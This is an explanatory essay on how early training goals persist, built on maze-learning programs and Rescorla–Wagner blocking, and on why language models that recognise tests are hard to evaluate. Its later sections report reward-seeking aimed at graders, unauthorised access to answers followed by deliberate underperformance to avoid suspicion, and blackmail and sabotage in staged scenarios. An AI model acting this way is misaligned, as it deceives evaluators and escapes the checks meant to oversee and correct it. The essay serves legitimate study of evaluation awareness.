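Most models go through several stages of training with different goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied how an early goal affects later ones, using much simpler programs that learned to find coloured shapes in a maze. A program gained 1 point for reaching its goal, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. Some programs had only one goal, and others had a second stage of training with a new goal.

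Brown and Young then put each program in mazes with two objects, many of which it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. They tested 108 programs on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each pair. Each program's choices were consistent enough that when the researchers scored the objects based on some of those choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the program would favour in about 90% of the other pairs.

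Programs still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the program favoured the shared feature more strongly but developed a weaker preference for the new one. The order of the two stages therefore affected the program's preferences.

Brown and Young say that Robert Rescorla's work on how animals learn associations partly inspired their explanation. In a rule he published with Allan Wagner in 1972, a learner compares the reward with the combined value of everything present:

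V ← V + α(r − total V)

Suppose colour and shape are equally easy to learn and the reward is 1. The table shows the values the older rule would produce.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Black diamonds, then red crosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, red already predicts half the reward when the crosses first appear, so less of the reward is left for the cross to predict. Leon Kamin found this effect in rats in the 1960s. A rat that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light that later came on with the noise. Brown and Young use a different model, whose few hidden values change in whatever direction would earn more reward, but the pattern in their programs is similar.

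Psychoanalysts thought that what children learn first is nearly permanent, and behaviourists thought it no harder to unlearn than anything else. The maze programs support the psychoanalysts less than they seem to, because the second stage of training contained only the new goal. A program trained first on diamonds therefore had no chance to learn that diamonds had stopped earning points. Solomon's dogs, which kept jumping after the shocks had ended, were in the same position. The programs also learned from pictures of mazes and had no language, so nobody could have told them that the goal had changed.

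### Models that suspect a test

Psychologists can leave a child alone to see what she does when she thinks nobody is watching. This is harder to do with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about AI and how people test it, and often recognize an experiment. Højmark and colleagues give two examples from their own work. One model sided with the user against the grader because it predicted that graders would reward that choice. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Researchers who looked only at the models' actions would count both as loyal.

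Their method reduces the problem because the model learns about the grader before the test rather than from it, but the model can still recognize the programming task or the broken promise as a test. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only when the model writes down what it is considering. Versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of their responses to tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, yet took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

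A model's suspicion that it is being graded can interfere with training as well as testing. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and others in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They suggest that such a model may be learning only what graders reward in each setting, much as a child may learn which rooms his mother can hear from.

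As a precaution against this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose training on text ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so that text could not have described it. The models could still have detected that the scenario looked staged. The researchers think Claude treated it as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. In a version about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

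If they are right, even a model's failure on the test is hard to interpret. A model that blackmails an imaginary executive may be willing to blackmail a real one, or it may have been playing a role, whereas a child who takes the forbidden toys when she is alone has shown that she does not reliably keep the rule.
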